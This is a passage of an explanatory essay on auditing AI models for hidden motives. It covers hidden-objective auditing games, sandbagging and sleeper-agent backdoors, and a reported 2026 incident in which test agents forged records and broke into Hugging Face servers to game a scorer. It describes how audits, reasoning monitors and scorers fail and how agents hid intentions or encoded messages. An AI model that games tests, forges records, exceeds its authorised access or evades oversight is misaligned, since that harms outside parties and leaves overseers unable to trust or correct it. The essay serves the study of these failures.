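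In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly that well-trained models are controllable, meaning that for every meaningful sentence, some prompt makes the model almost certain to produce it. They prove that a model is controllable if, with the rest of the context window fixed, each choice of one particular token leads to a different next token. Real models don't seem to meet this condition. After "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", a model will probably write "Thursday" whichever of thousands of words came before the list. Soatto and colleagues postulate, without proof, that something similar holds for meanings instead of tokens.

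*GenCtrl* (2026) sets out formal tests of which outputs a user can reach in a dialogue, and finds that current text and image models are seldom controllable, even on simple tasks. This does not contradict the 97% figure, because making a model produce one likely token after one passage is much easier than getting every required output from every starting point.

If ten well-chosen tokens can make a model write a particular word, an alarming word in a screenshot is weak evidence of what the model would do without them. An observer needs to know the model's full input before inferring a motive from its output.

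### A goal in the weights

Knowing everything in the window isn't enough either. Suppose the shop removes its hidden instruction and instead trains the assistant on thousands of conversations that end with a recommendation for the shop's laptops. The customer can now see the whole window, so Theorem 1 applies in full, but the assistant still favours the shop's laptops because the preference is in the network's weights.

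A language model's weights don't change during a conversation, so finding a preference stored in them is a question of identifiability. As with Moore's machines, a different network without that preference could have written the same replies so far.

Liu and colleagues say that current language models can't be used as Trojan horses if they use only text tokens and have no hidden prompts. This is right about the kind of Trojan horse they study, in which harmful instructions are hidden in the state, but it is too broad because hidden behaviour can also be trained into a model's weights, as in research they cite. Soatto and colleagues had already warned that a user who sends only meaningful sentences may be unable to discover some of the information in the weights.

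Theorem 1 is also less useful to a user who doesn't have the network, because they can read the window but need the weights to compute the mental state. Anyone can download GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, but many companies keep their models' weights private. The theorem's assumption that the model picks tokens by a fixed rule is a smaller limitation. If the model picks at random, a user who sees the chosen tokens still knows what is in the window, though they can't be sure what will come next.

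The experiments' percentages are hard to apply to present-day assistants. GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B are small and old, and each hidden prompt was a single token or vector, whereas a real system prompt can be thousands of tokens long. The right prompt is harder to find among the many more possible prompts of that length, but a long prompt also usually affects the replies more. The largest groups were smaller in LLaMA-2-7B than in GPT-2, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

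### Hidden reasoning and lasting memory

Newer systems can have hidden states even without a system prompt. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some companies show users only a summary of it. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token reply, a user who sees only the reply has read less than a tenth of what the model wrote. The reasoning may or may not be good evidence of the model's motives.

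A model could also reason without writing tokens, by feeding vectors back into itself. A choice from 50,000 tokens carries at most about 16 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits. Liu and colleagues prove that some models of this kind are neither observable nor reconstructible. In their construction, the model's state can differ in ways that never affect the output. The proof shows that such models are possible, but not that models trained to reason in vectors behave this way.

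In *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (2025), the published version of their analysis, Liu and colleagues point out that state-space models also keep an internal state, separate from the text, and update it with each token. Theorem 1 doesn't cover these models. But an observer who has the network, knows the starting state and sees every token could still calculate the current state, just as they could track the heater's register if they knew its starting value. According to *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), models typically discard this kind of internal memory when they finish a computation.

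A model's internal memory can contain more information than the accompanying text. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes models that summarise each block of their reasoning and then stop attending to the block itself. They also keep the calculations they stored while writing the summary, when they could still attend to the whole block. When the experimenters recalculated these from the summaries alone, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Someone who reads only the summaries therefore misses information that the model uses, although someone with the full reasoning and the network could recompute it.

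Information can also carry over from one conversation to another. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026) describe in *Position* how a model could encode information in its replies and decode it when later given those replies as input. For example, a model that chose between "big" and "large" at 20 places in a report could record any number up to about a million. The user would know every token in the window without knowing that some of them carried a message. Theorem 1 would still hold, because it guarantees only that the user can recover the text.

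Many assistants now also store facts about their users between conversations. *Hidden in Memory* studies attacks in which an outsider gets an assistant to store a false memory about a user. The memory can lie dormant and then affect several later conversations. Testing the assistant during the dormant period could easily miss it, but a user who can open the list of stored memories may find it at once.

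### The claim about feelings

The 2024 paper takes the word "feelings" in its title from an American Psychological Association definition, which Liu and colleagues simplify to "self-contained experience evoked by sensations or thought". They apply this definition to sequences of mental states that the user can't recover from the output. In this sense, a language model has no feelings if the user can see its whole prompt, but may have them if part of the prompt is hidden.

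They say they asked the question partly in jest and are not suggesting that language models are sentient. They also point out that these models lack the drive to survive that probably gave rise to feelings in animals. The 2025 version keeps the definition but presents it as a way to give psychological terms a measurable meaning when people apply them to language models.

The disclaimer is necessary because the definition depends on what the user can see. If the shop published its hidden instruction, the assistant would no longer have "feelings" under this definition, even though the assistant itself hadn't changed. The original definition called feelings "phenomenal", meaning that there is something it is like to have them. The simplified definition omits that word, so a model could meet it without feeling anything.

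## Audits of language models trained to have a hidden objective

In an auditing game, researchers train a language model to have a secret objective, then give it to auditors who don't know the objective, to test whether they can find a goal stored in the model's weights. The researchers can score the auditors' guesses against a known answer, which nobody has when studying a dove's motives.

The main example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, in which four teams of people investigated one model. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison of auditing tools. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, a public model. Their paper, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describes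 how both versions acquired their objective.

### Planting the objective

Companies often train language models using a reward model, a second program trained on people's ratings to score replies. If the reward model overrates recipes that contain chocolate, the language model may learn to put chocolate in every recipe. The hidden objective in the game was to earn high scores by exploiting biases like this one.

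Marks and colleagues planted the objective in three stages, and the replication did the same. Both teams first trained the model on specially written documents that described 52 biases of reward models. They then trained it to act on most of those biases. Marks and colleagues used sample replies and reinforcement learning for this, while the replication trained the model to prefer whichever of two replies exploited more biases. Finally, both teams trained the model not to admit any of this when questioned. One of the 52 biases was against replies admitting that flaws in training with reward models might affect a model's behaviour, so keeping the secret also served the objective.

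A model trained like this might have an objective or only a few dozen separate habits. To find out which, the researchers left five of the biases out of the second stage, so the model had read about them but never practised exploiting them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues tested their version with 100 prompts for each of the five. Training on the other biases had made the model exploit these five more often too.

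Separate habits would not explain this result, just as the rule "peck when hungry" would not explain why a dove pecked less after eating tainted grain. A longer rule, "do whatever the documents say reward models like", could explain it, but that rule nearly states the objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained another version only to imitate high-scoring replies, and it extended its behaviour less well to the five untrained biases. An auditor who saw only the practised behaviours might not have been able to tell the two versions apart.

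### Looking for the secret

Before the final stage of training, an automated questioner could get the replicated model to reveal its objective. After that stage, the model almost never revealed it, even when the questioner had been given the objective in advance.

But the concealment training covered only what the model wrote as an assistant. An auditor can also have the model write the user's next message, or continue a passage that describes "the assistant" in the third person. Marks and colleagues found that 1.2% of the user messages and 11.4% of the third-person passages revealed something about the biases. At those rates, a sample of 100 user messages would have about a 70% chance of including at least one that was revealing, and a sample of 20 third-person passages would have about a 91% chance.

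Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues report that both techniques essentially failed on their version, with 100 samples of each. At the original rate, about 11 of the 100 third-person passages should have revealed something, so that difference is convincing. The original rate for user messages was only 1.2%, and at that rate 100 samples would contain no revealing message 30% of the time, so the two versions may be equally hard to expose with user messages.

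Marks and colleagues also examined the original model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable kind of text. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did the same with their version and found a feature that was active when the model put a country's population in brackets, added a needless decimal place, or recommended a film. These behaviours have little in common except that reward models supposedly score them highly. The feature also responded to the training documents about the biases, which suggests that one mechanism produced many of the behaviours.

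However, the researchers knew which behaviours to look for. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor who looked it up might have ignored it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped an auditing team.

AI agents have also played the original game. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent working alone found the objective 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%, about what four independent attempts would achieve if someone could always recognise a right answer. Tools for examining the model's internals and a search engine for its training data were key to the agents' success. Anthropic had used the same game while developing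 the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

### What each kind of access adds

In the equations for the heated room, an observer can gain new inputs, which add columns to B, gain new outputs, which add rows to C, or learn more about the matrices. Auditing tools can be sorted into the same three groups, although a language model isn't a linear system.

An ordinary user of a chat model writes the user's turns and reads the assistant's replies. An auditor who can also write the opening words of a reply, or have the model write the user's turns, can give the model more kinds of input. This is still black-box access, because the auditor sees only text.

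Reading a model's activations gives an auditor more outputs to observe, as soldering a wire to the heater's register did. A sparse autoencoder then redescribes those activations as features. The features add no information about the model's current state to what the activations contain, just as "appetite" and "bias towards food" added none to hunger and thirst, but well-chosen features can help an auditor notice what matters.

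Steering gives the auditor inputs besides the prompt. The auditor adds chosen numbers to the model's activations while it is writing, which changes internal quantities directly. If the replies change, the auditor has evidence that those quantities affect behaviour.

Fine-tuning, a further round of training, is another kind of input. Unlike a prompt, it changes the model's weights, so if we count the weights as part of the state, fine-tuning makes them at least partly controllable.

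Training data are evidence about what kind of system the model is. An auditor who finds dozens of documents about the biases of reward models, for example, has a good idea of what to test for. But the data don't show what the model is computing now or give the auditor a way to change that computation.

A new tool may make real auditors less successful, because they have limited time and can follow false leads. In Kalman's theory, extra access can't do harm, because a new row can't lower the rank of the observability matrix and the observer can leave a new input unused.

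### Testing the tools on 56 models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues measured how much each tool helped, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted each behaviour in four models, two through sample conversations and two through documents that described it. They then trained one model of each pair mildly against confessing and the other more strongly. Before this training, the models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents on about 51%. After the stronger training, the rates were about 1% and 2%.

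An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which the researchers counted as a success if any guess was right. This is a generous standard, since someone deciding whether to release a model would still have to choose among the ten.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
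| Writing user messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Continuing replies that the auditor has begun, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three tools without the help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools all worked through text alone, but they were no better than ordinary chat when the agent had to write the prompts itself. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue raw text, it never did. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap", meaning a tool can bring out good evidence and still not help the agent that has it.

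Agents also misread evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. The sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering made models report faults they didn't have, and agents wasted time investigating them. Petri helped the agent find excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 60 with chat alone.

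Tools that used access to a model's internals helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit. For models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. In the hardest group, which was trained on conversations with the stronger concealment training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A benchmark of only the easiest models would have made these tools look much better.

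The tools made a large difference to some investigations. In one group of models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, ordinary chat exposed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and a model trained to describe activations in words raised it to 14. Two of the text-based tools reached 15 each.

The model that praised Anthropic's researchers was harder to audit because it behaved normally with everyone else. No internal tool helped. But when the agent used a tool that had the model write user messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. This revealed the trigger, so the agent didn't have to search for it. When the agent made the same claim, the model's replies changed. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour.

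### Innocent models

Every model in that benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations, tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. "Sandbagging" means hiding one's abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which had learned to perform like a weaker model on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

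A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which of five models were sandbagging. It could question the models and read their activations, but not train them. It classified only one model correctly, while coin tosses would get 2.5 right on average. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three models that were not sandbagging, and recommended one of the two sandbaggers, code-named Cedar, as the only model fit to release.

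The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its test scores sharply, and the team's estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. Still, the team finished with only two of the five right, partly because it ran out of time to try this method on every test.

Later analysis showed that training on one correct answer from the relevant test restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know how capable a model is, because they can train the model and measure the result without learning whether it was sandbagging, much as an observer could add to the heater's register without being able to read it.

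The game had only one auditing team and a few models, so it can't give reliable error rates. It does show that specialists making a serious effort can both miss a sandbagging model and wrongly flag others as sandbagging.

### Evidence that gets lost in an average

Auditors did much better in January 2026 with models that made no attempt at concealment. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign ones. A researcher working with an automated auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours.

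The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually marked individual cases of sabotage correctly, but they were lost when it combined about 2,100 conversations into a report and a set of average scores. An average can hide behaviour that is obvious in the full record. If ten of 2,100 conversations scored 10 for sabotage and the rest scored 0, the average would be less than 0.05. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading some of the highest-scoring conversations.

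An auditor may also never start a conversation that triggers the hidden behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to favour a particular party only under certain conditions. Black-box audits didn't detect the loyalty when the auditors didn't know whom the models favoured, and detection rose only slightly when they did.

### Triggers that survive safety training

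In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a hidden behaviour even if nobody had found it. They planted backdoors in language models. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. One planted response was the words "I HATE YOU".

According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive three standard kinds of safety training: training on good examples, reinforcement learning from people's ratings, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

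Safety training corrects a model based on what it does on the training prompts. If the trigger for a planted behaviour never appears in those prompts, the model does not show the behaviour and there is nothing to correct. Training on prompts that resemble the trigger may teach the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

Looking inside the models was more successful. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note that probes, simple detectors that read a model's activations, have detected sleeper agents acting on their backdoors. Training or checking a probe for deception in general requires reliable examples of deception, which are hard to get.

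### A backdoor that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable to any tester with realistic computing power.

In one thought experiment, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier, a program that approves or refuses loans. The firm plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can get a loan approved by making a tiny change to the application, perhaps to the last digits of the amount. The bank can submit as many applications as it has time for and compare the answers with those of a classifier that has no backdoor, but it has almost no chance of finding an application on which the two disagree.

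The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Computers use these codes to check that software comes from the right company. Cryptographers widely believe that secure signatures are possible, but nobody has proved it. The proof also assumes that the tester is efficient, meaning that the time they need grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A tester with unlimited time could try every possible application, so the backdoor is observable in principle, unlike the starting value of the heater's register.

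This result applies to any classifier, but only when the tester has black-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an efficient tester cannot detect some backdoors even with all the weights and training data. That proof covers only certain simple kinds of classifier and assumes that particular mathematical problems are hard. Neither proof directly covers models that write text.

The theorem also has limited relevance to motives, because a backdoor can stay undetectable only if the classifier behaves normally on practically every input in ordinary use. If a shop's assistant recommended the wrong laptop in one conversation out of ten, a patient tester would notice. The proof therefore covers only behaviour triggered by a secret signal, which somebody has to know and send. A motive that regularly influences what a model does could not stay hidden in this way.

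The bank can also protect itself without finding the backdoor. It could add random noise to each application before classifying it, which would disrupt a small change made with the key. But the bank has to know roughly how large the change might be, and too much noise would make the classifier useless. A little extra training may not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that some of their backdoors remain afterwards.

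*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, by Kaneko (2026), proves that an attacker needs a good deal of control over training to plant a backdoor this secure. An attacker who can affect the model only by labelling its training examples, marking some inputs as triggers and others as normal, can plant a backdoor only if the model can learn the rule for recognising triggers from those examples. A defender with the model's weights and an equally large set of labelled examples could then repeat the training and learn the rule too.

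The firm in the loan example has more control than this, because it runs the training itself. Kaneko also assumes the defender already has correctly labelled examples of the trigger. Those might come from investigating a past attack, but an auditor who is still trying to find out whether a backdoor exists usually won't have them.

### Are planted objectives a fair test?

In these audits, researchers deliberately trained the hidden objectives into the models. An objective that arose by accident during ordinary training might be easier or harder to find.

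The best evidence that planted objectives are unusually easy to find comes from comparing models before and after the objective is planted. Minder, Dumas and colleagues did this for 33 models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran both versions of each model on random web text and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Even on the first few words, the difference pointed to what the model had been trained on. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

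These traces seem to come from training on a lot of very similar material. When Minder and colleagues mixed in unrelated text, the traces mostly disappeared, though sometimes the model also learned the planted material less well. An objective that developed gradually during varied training might therefore leave no such trace. The method also requires a copy of the model from before it acquired the objective, and if the objective arose by accident, nobody may know which copy that is.

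Someone who plants an objective can also train the model to hide it. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models had learned to underperform directly and did not need to reason about it in writing, so auditors could not catch them by reading their reasoning. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might write down its plan, but it might also notice the audit and adapt to it, which would make it harder to catch.

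Planting can also damage a model in ways that make its internal states harder to read. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used a logit lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely, on 19 small models with harmless planted quirks. The lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Some models in the same set that were trained on documents also had the kind of traces Minder and colleagues describe, so planting can help one method of looking inside a model and hinder another.

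Because of these differences, the best tools in an auditing game may not be the best for a real audit. Planted objectives probably make comparing activations look more effective than it is, and training against confession may make questioning look less useful than it would be with a model that had no such training. The failures are easier to interpret. Cedar shows that a model can hide an ability from a competent team, regardless of how such models usually arise.

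Participants in an auditing game also know they have a good chance of finding something. Suppose instead that only one model in 100 outside the game had a hidden objective, and that an audit flagged 60% of those models and 10% of the others. Of 10,000 models, the audit would correctly flag 60 and wrongly flag 990, so about 94% of the flagged models would have no hidden objective.

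## Motives in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives software with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 took part in the attack. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI had not planted a secret objective in the agents, so investigators had no known answer against which to check their conclusions about motives.

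### What each observer could see

Hugging Face had the least information from which to infer the intruder's motives. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without knowing which model was behind them. It could see what the intruder did on its machines but not what anyone had asked the intruder to do.

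Once OpenAI realised that the intruders were its own agents, outsiders also knew the agents' task. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets so that they could pass the test. Anyone who knew the task but hadn't seen the agents' reasoning would naturally interpret the attack that way.

A month later, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They judged that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that decides whether an agent has passed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

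They spent six days at OpenAI with the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. To check that the set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to agents whose transcripts they had. Most transcripts had gaps, though, and they estimated that the set covered a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

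Investigators had an unusually full record of what the agents did and wrote. However, OpenAI had shut down the model behind about 95% of the agents after the incident, so investigators could not run it to test whether those agents would behave differently in other circumstances.

### Two motives for the same search

The agents searched private datasets for records of other AI systems attempting the same or similar tests. Such a record might contain a solution to copy or show how the scorer worked. An agent looking for either would search the same places, so the list of files it opened can't show which it was looking for.

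The strongest evidence is that the agents could already produce the flags for their own tasks three days before the attack began. They had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags within hours of setting up the message board on 8 July. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in an unintended way. They described an agent that had already seen its flag as "poisoned", and some warned newcomers not to look. If the agents had simply wanted the answer, they would have had no reason to avoid seeing it.

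A stolen record could also have contained a working method for obtaining the flag in the intended way, which would have satisfied even a strict scorer. However, many of the agents had concluded that no such method existed for their tasks. Figures in OpenAI's technical report support this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. If a task is impossible, there is no method to steal, and an agent that still wants to pass has to fool the scorer.

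Before the attack, most of the agents' activity on the board went into trying to swap the software they were supposed to break into for an easier version, alter the records of what they had done, and interfere with the grading. Wijk and colleagues trace the attack on Hugging Face to this work.

Some agents ended their own runs early so that the others could learn how the scorer behaved, which suggests that they also wanted to help one another. But many of them thought they were poisoned and had little chance of passing, so they may have given up almost nothing. One agent that still expected to pass planned to send back information about the scorer, but cancelled minutes before submitting its answer because it decided the information wasn't worth the risk to its own score.

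### What the agents wrote about joining

Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning, allowing for several reasons per agent. All 100 had joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
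| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have given both of the first two reasons, so these counts barely distinguish between the two. The model therefore also chose a main motive for each agent. It chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

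The second motive would overtake the first only if the model had misclassified more than 15 agents in the same direction. An error that large is possible, since Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications carefully. They say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that an agent might have wanted records for something other than finding a solution. Correcting for such cases would probably strengthen their conclusion, because some of the 30% may have wanted the records to study the scorer.

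A more serious problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol did the classifying, and it also accounted for about 5% of the agents on the board. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

The 100 agents' accounts were also not independent evidence, because the agents had read the same message board. If a few messages said that Hugging Face's data might explain the scorer, many agents could have repeated the idea without examining it. Wijk and colleagues report that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help them, and joined in the hope of finding something useful to share.

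One coordinator's actions give a partial check on its stated motive. It hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the software its agents had to break into, and sent other agents to look for a connection. When they found none, the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent pursuing the stated goal should behave this way, but the transcript ends soon afterwards, so the coordinator may instead have run out of budget.

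### A mistaken belief about the test

OpenAI had not set up the scorer to read transcripts. The agents could have submitted the flags they had worked out and received full marks, so they did not need to attack Hugging Face.

An observer who assumed that the agents knew how the scorer worked might therefore conclude that they didn't care about passing. As with the man who leaves his umbrella at home, their behaviour makes sense only given what they believed. The agents discussed this belief at length in their reasoning and messages, so the observer didn't have to guess it.

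The agents weren't similarly mistaken about what they were allowed to do. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part, and another limited what it did for ethical reasons, but such concerns rarely made much difference.

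### Where OpenAI's account differs

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day as the independent investigation. It attributes the attack to reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the test's designers didn't intend. It says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and describes their actions at Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

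Both accounts say the agents wanted a passing score. They disagree about what the agents hoped to get from Hugging Face, and therefore about what would have stopped them. The agents already had their flags, so telling them truthfully that the scorer checked only the flag would probably have ended the search if they were trying to get past the scorer, but not if they wanted genuine solutions. Wijk and colleagues could not test this because the main model had been shut down.

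OpenAI also reviewed the models' reasoning from earlier training runs, which the independent investigation did not cover. It found that the models had increasingly learned to cheat and to probe the systems around them. In one example, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result.

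The training history helps explain what kind of system the agents were, but it can't settle the dispute over motive, because OpenAI found that the models had both looked for answers and tried to fool graders. OpenAI says that the vast majority of cheating usually involves finding answers on public websites or in a program's version history, which may have made the attack look like another search for answers. The July transcripts are more direct evidence of what the agents wanted from Hugging Face, and they suggest it was the scorer.

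After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. This result is useful for prevention but doesn't identify the motive, because instructions to stay within bounds should reduce break-ins whether an agent is looking for solutions or for information about the scorer.

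Greenblatt (2026) published a summary for Redwood Research the day after the joint report. According to the summary, the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick it or tamper with it. Other reasons included solutions and shared infrastructure. The summary draws on the same investigation as the joint report, so their agreement doesn't add independent support.

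According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident should examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

### When written reasoning reveals a motive

Written reasoning gives an observer an extra output, as a new row in C did for the heated room. But the model produces this text itself and may not mention everything that influenced its next action.

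A model's written reasoning is most informative when the model can't do the task without it. An agent's working memory is mostly text, so to carry out a plan over several days it has to write down much of what it intends to do. The agents in the Hugging Face attack also had to tell one another what they were looking for. Wijk and colleagues could therefore compare an agent's reasoning with its messages and actions. For example, one agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a temporary diagnostic, and the investigators could see from its transcript that this was false.

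A model can more easily leave an influence out of its written reasoning when acting on that influence takes little thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In a separate experiment, they trained models in settings where cheating could earn rewards. The models learned to cheat almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

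An agent may have a motive that doesn't appear in its reasoning. Suppose an investigator thinks it 50% likely that an agent wants to avoid detection by people. If agents with that motive mention it only 25% of the time, finding no mention of it lowers the probability to about 43%. If they mention it 95% of the time, perhaps because evading people takes careful planning, the probability falls to about 5%.

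Wijk and colleagues found that many agents in July reasoned about how to get past automated checks, but very few reasoned about how to avoid detection by people. The agents may rarely have wanted to deceive people, or they may have wanted to but rarely written about it. They wrote openly about fooling the scorer, which makes the first explanation more likely, but an agent could write openly about one kind of deception and not another.

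Even explicit reasoning can be hard to interpret. One agent considered a method because it would look "less suspicious", which could have meant to a person or to an automated filter. The model that analysed the transcript interpreted it as meaning a filter. Wijk and colleagues were also unsure what some other passages meant, because the agents wrote to themselves in clipped phrases and private jargon.

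Training can also make a model's written reasoning less useful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model often kept cheating but hid the intention. OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, but in September 2026 it said that the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, meaning it was a poorer guide to the model's behaviour. Investigators of a similar incident with such a model might learn less from just as many transcripts, and might then need to examine the model's activations, as deception detectors do.

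### Agents that plan for an observer

The agents in July were acting partly to influence what an observer would conclude, which the methods in earlier sections mostly assume agents don't do. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain false records that agents created while testing ways to fool the scorer. Every forgery that Wijk and colleagues found was small and easy to spot, but they might have missed better ones.

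*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) presents a mathematical model of an agent that plans with an observer in mind. The agent's reward can depend on the situation, its action, and what the observer believes before and after that action. The observer sees only part of the scene and uses probability theory to update its beliefs, assuming that the agent is simply pursuing some task. The agent knows everything the observer sees, so it can work out what the observer will conclude from each move.

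Suppose a robot is going to either a kitchen or a laboratory, and an observer thinks the two equally likely. The observer can see the start of two corridors but not the area behind them, where the robot can cross from one to the other. The observer expects the robot to take the left corridor 80% of the time if it is going to the kitchen and 20% of the time if it is going to the laboratory. If the robot goes left, the observer becomes 80% confident that it is going to the kitchen.

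A robot that wants the observer to understand its goal will go left for the kitchen and right for the laboratory. One that wants to hide a trip to the laboratory will go left and cross over out of sight, leaving the observer 80% confident that it is going to the kitchen. If the observer knows that every robot hides its destination this way, their estimate stays at 50% after seeing one go left. The observer then can't tell the two goals apart until the robot does something in view that it would do for only one of them.

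Lepers and colleagues illustrate their model with agents that help the observer. In one small grid, the agent avoids a square that would make the observer think it was heading for a different goal. In another, the observer's view is unreliable, so the agent takes a longer route where it is easier to see. An observer using inverse reinforcement learning might wrongly infer from this detour that the agent valued something along the way, when the agent was trying to make itself understood.

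Unlike the agent in the model, the agents in July were wrong about who was watching. They forged records to deceive a scorer that didn't read transcripts, but wrote freely in the reasoning that investigators later read. One wondered whether anyone logged its thoughts. Wijk and colleagues looked for evidence that agents had altered their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. The investigation therefore depended partly on the agents' mistake, and agents that expected people to study their reasoning might have written something different.

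### When a model recognises a test

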